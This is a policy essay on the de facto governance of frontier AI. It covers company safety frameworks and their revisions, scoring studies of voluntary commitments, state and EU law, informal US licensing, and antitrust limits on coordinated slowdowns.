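"AI" was already an umbrella term. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, quote a European Union advisory body that called it "a catch-all term". "Frontier AI", which became common in policy debates in 2023, refers only to the most capable general-purpose models. It gave companies, safety researchers and governments a shared name for what they were worried about, and governments began to fund institutes to test such models.

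The Bletchley summit looks like the clinching event for the term "frontier AI". Governments at the summit declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and the word "frontier" later appeared in the name of the Seoul commitments and in a Californian law. But Rip and Voß caution that people can recognise a clinching event only in retrospect.

The term affects what gets attention as well as what gets funding. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a broader remit. The nanotechnology agenda had narrowed in a similar way to the safety of particles.

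Companies can also use the label "frontier" for their own concerns. Cohere's "frontier" framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. METR explains that Cohere focuses on risks to its business customers.

### Expectations that became requirements

When companies wrote these rules, most of the capabilities they covered did not exist yet, so the rules depended on expectations. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, calls Rip a pioneer of the sociology of expectations and notes that he supervised Harro van Lente's doctoral thesis. Van Lente described a cycle in which a promise brings researchers money and time but eventually becomes a requirement to deliver. Ulnicane and colleagues apply his later work to AI policy. As more people share an expectation, they gradually translate it into guidelines and specifications.

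The expectation behind frontier frameworks was mainly of harm. Developers said that future models might help novices build weapons, and then came under pressure to say how they would detect this and what they would do about it. Audétat argues that visions of technology compete for attention, and that popularity makes them compelling to investors and policymakers, whether they inspire enthusiasm or concern. A warning about a very powerful model could therefore also help promote it.

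It matters, then, whose expectations get through. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three accounts of AI risk, using one text for each:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless countries jointly halt or strictly control its development.
- The investor Marc Andreessen sees technology as the solution to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle.
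- The Distributed AI Research Institute is concerned with present injustices, and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each story makes some policies seem reasonable and others unthinkable. Their evidence is suggestive at best, since they analyse three manifestos and do not trace how any of them influenced a particular decision. Still, the comparison helps explain what the frameworks contain. The frameworks take the idea of catastrophic capabilities from the first story, but they let development continue as long as safeguards keep up, which is closer to what Andreessen wants. The third story is mostly missing, since under a typical framework a company stops because a model is too dangerous, and seldom because the people it affects do not want it.

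For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly about 2017 to 2019. Galanos found that public figures without technical expertise had done much to shape the debate, and that many specialists admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funding. By 2023 specialists were much more prominent in the debate. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a short public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

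Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examine hype and tentative governance in national AI strategies. Their work and the studies above come closest to studying AI in Rip's terms. None of them applies his concept of de facto governance to frontier AI, and nobody else appears to have.

### Who played Swiss Re's part?

Swiss Re legitimised a worry that promoters of nanotechnology had been denying. Leading AI developers had publicly acknowledged extreme risks by the middle of 2023, so there was less for an insurer to legitimise. No insurer seems to have changed the debate about frontier AI as Swiss Re did the one about nanoparticles. Insurers could still become important through what they agree to cover and at what price.

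METR is perhaps the nearest equivalent to Swiss Re. It does not develop or sell AI models, and both companies and governments have used its ideas. But Swiss Re had its own money at stake and could work from published science and its own contracts, while METR often needs a developer's permission to examine the models it assesses.

### Where the comparison with nanotechnology is weak

Nanotechnology involved many laboratories, firms and funding agencies, whereas a few rich companies control frontier AI. Even in policy documents from before 2019, Ulnicane and colleagues found criticism of an "oligopoly" of large companies for neglecting society's needs. The leaders of so few companies can talk to one another directly, so ordinary bargaining might explain some of what looks like entanglement. A change of mind at one company can also weaken the whole pattern, which became a concern when, in February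 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

The if-then rule also has known authors, who wanted others to adopt it. METR describes responsible scaling policies as "designed" to be a first step. This doesn't count against calling the result de facto governance, because the result doesn't match the design very well. METR wanted widespread adoption of policies with all of its key components, but by its own count a third of the published frameworks had no conditions for halting development. The Royal Society's categories for climate engineering had known authors too, but no single person or group designed the influence they eventually had.

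Outside evaluators' dependence on companies is a more serious problem, because it affects who can find out whether anyone is following the rules. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

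The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record does not show which account is right. In both, OpenAI decided what its staff could tell an outside evaluator and could dismiss people it believed had exceeded those limits.

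## How far the AI norms bind, and what happens when governments adopt them

Outsiders who want to know whether AI companies keep their safety promises mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House pledge by July 2024. It breaks the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and checks them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

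Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure.) A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, although half of the 16 made no models that produce either.

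Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, against 41% for the other ten companies. This fits Rip's idea that soft law gets its force from ties between actors, but the members may have been doing more of these things before they signed. Nobody can tell from the scores which explanation is right, because the White House set up no way to monitor what companies changed after signing.

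### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding, but that doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

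These scores measure how firmly a company has committed itself in writing, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, published in August.

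Evaluators with inside access can get further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. It also said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and METR was free to publish that view. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's second opinion is still useful, but readers can't check it.

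### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their rules

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists both new and loosened requirements. In October 2024, the company added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, but it also stopped specifying its tests in advance. The same revision allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments instead of three, because three months had left too little time for thorough work.

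In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. That month it also narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that people seeking a biological weapon were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry. It explains this as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one stops while others carry on. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

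The remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
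- If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these clauses requires a delay when careless competitors are close behind, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

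In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals. Later versions let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promised not to restrict what those reviewers publish, apart from confidential information. But in July 2026 it cut back on internal disclosure by limiting the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted reports to 200 employees.

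OpenAI made its main changes in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated persuasion as a risk to test for before release, and planned to handle it through terms of service and monitoring. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but could now release a "high" risk model with safeguards and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

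### Does competition dissolve the norms?

These revisions could mean that companies drop informal norms once they become burdensome. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an Anthropic executive's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the rewrite abandons many earlier commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can fall across the industry when several companies measure their risks against each other's.

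Such norms could also survive by being revised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse. Some of the new goals have had results. For example, Anthropic says that in October 2026 it finished building an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards, which it had planned to do by January 2027.

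Anthropic weakened its rules on when to stop but mostly strengthened its rules on disclosure. If competition were simply dissolving the norms, companies would loosen their rules and add nothing. The norms are instead adapting in a direction that suits the company, since publishing a report usually costs much less than holding back a model.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. On November 30, the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. This pause covers only general releases,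 and because Anthropic made it at its own discretion, the company can also end it when it chooses.

Rip's concepts help explain why both readings seem partly right. Anthropic weakened its promise because of what it expected competitors to do. Chipmakers also coordinate by anticipating each other's actions, but here anticipatory coordination led to weaker commitments. The competitor clauses are also a written example of entanglement, since they make one company's precautions depend on everyone else's.

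The same ties can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but competition for scarce researchers could plausibly work this way.

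### From company policy to law

Legislators have made part of this practice compulsory. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which also requires a framework.

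CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compares these texts in detail.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the developer's annual revenue is at least $500 million | The same | Those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and others that the European AI Office designates |
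| Outside evaluation | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | The same | Required, with exceptions |
| Time limit for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control | The same | Also large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights |

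Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This changes the norm even where the legislature copied it closely, because someone other than the company can now enforce it. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published its own version in May and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond what the law requires. The norm seems to have split into a document written to meet legal requirements and a voluntary one that contains the more ambitious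 promises, which the company can revise when it likes.

The law has also added to the risks that OpenAI covers. The contents list of its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", which the European code covers. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed the closely related risk of persuasion from its own framework.

### Prototyping or capture?

CSIS found that the most demanding American bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It sees this as useful experimentation, with the voluntary frameworks serving as prototypes that let legislators see which requirements companies could meet before imposing them on everyone. Companies and governments developed the rules together between 2023 and 2025, often with the same people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group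 on the European code.

A less friendly description is that companies wrote their own rules. Legislators dropped the RAISE Act's ban on releasing high-risk models, and removed compulsory outside evaluation from both that act and SB 53. CSIS attributes such losses largely to industry opposition. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) criticised a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill for overriding so much state law that passing nothing might be as good. When Amodei proposed federal legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

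Prototyping explains well why laws in different places are similar, but capture better explains what they leave out, since most of the dropped provisions would have limited companies' discretion. That doesn't prove the dropped provisions were good. Legislators have also sometimes gone beyond industry practice, as when Illinois approved a bill that makes outside evaluation compulsory.

CSIS itself points out the weakness of copying what companies already do. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model could find software vulnerabilities. No authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and another company might have released the model.

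### Licensing without a law

In June 2026, a US executive order set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement, and Just Security, a legal and policy publication, argued that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create one.

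On June 12, before that framework was in place, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and restored them on July 1. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and that OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

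The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which added that officials had reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it. In October, the legal publication Lawfare also described a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration quoted by PYMNTS, described the approvals as "opaque, almost vibes-based".

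In the phrase "de facto licensing", "de facto" means that something happens in practice, whatever the law says. Rip's de facto governance also requires that the pattern not be the result of any single actor's design, and this arrangement doesn't meet that condition. The Commerce Department issued the directive, and the administration put pressure on OpenAI. Both are informal or improvised uses of state power by identifiable officials. They also go beyond the shadow of hierarchy, because the government actually intervened.

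The difference matters for accountability. A company can challenge an official's order in court, and Congress can demand the reasons for it, but neither is possible with a pattern that no one designed. Calling the licensing system de facto governance in Rip's sense would make it harder to see who created it, when the administration is already keeping the details secret.

De facto governance could still develop around these interventions. If developers begin to delay releases because they expect officials to object, and customers and investors plan for the delay, the practice might continue after those officials leave. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 isn't an example of this yet, because the company was responding to direct pressure.

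### When rivals slow down together

Companies that want to avoid racing each other face a different legal problem. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

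On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that the plaintiffs claim company leaders' public support for slowing down amounts to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

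American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors but generally leaves a company free to slow down on its own. Rip's mechanisms fall between these two cases. Companies that watch each other and adjust may all slow down without agreeing to, and from outside this can look much like a secret agreement. Explaining more openly what they expect of one another gives a plaintiff more evidence.

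The law therefore makes it riskier to solve the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. A company can legally stop alone but may achieve little, and companies that agree to stop together risk a lawsuit. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Amodei's November essay instead proposes that Congress set speed limits by law, so that companies would not need to agree on them among themselves.
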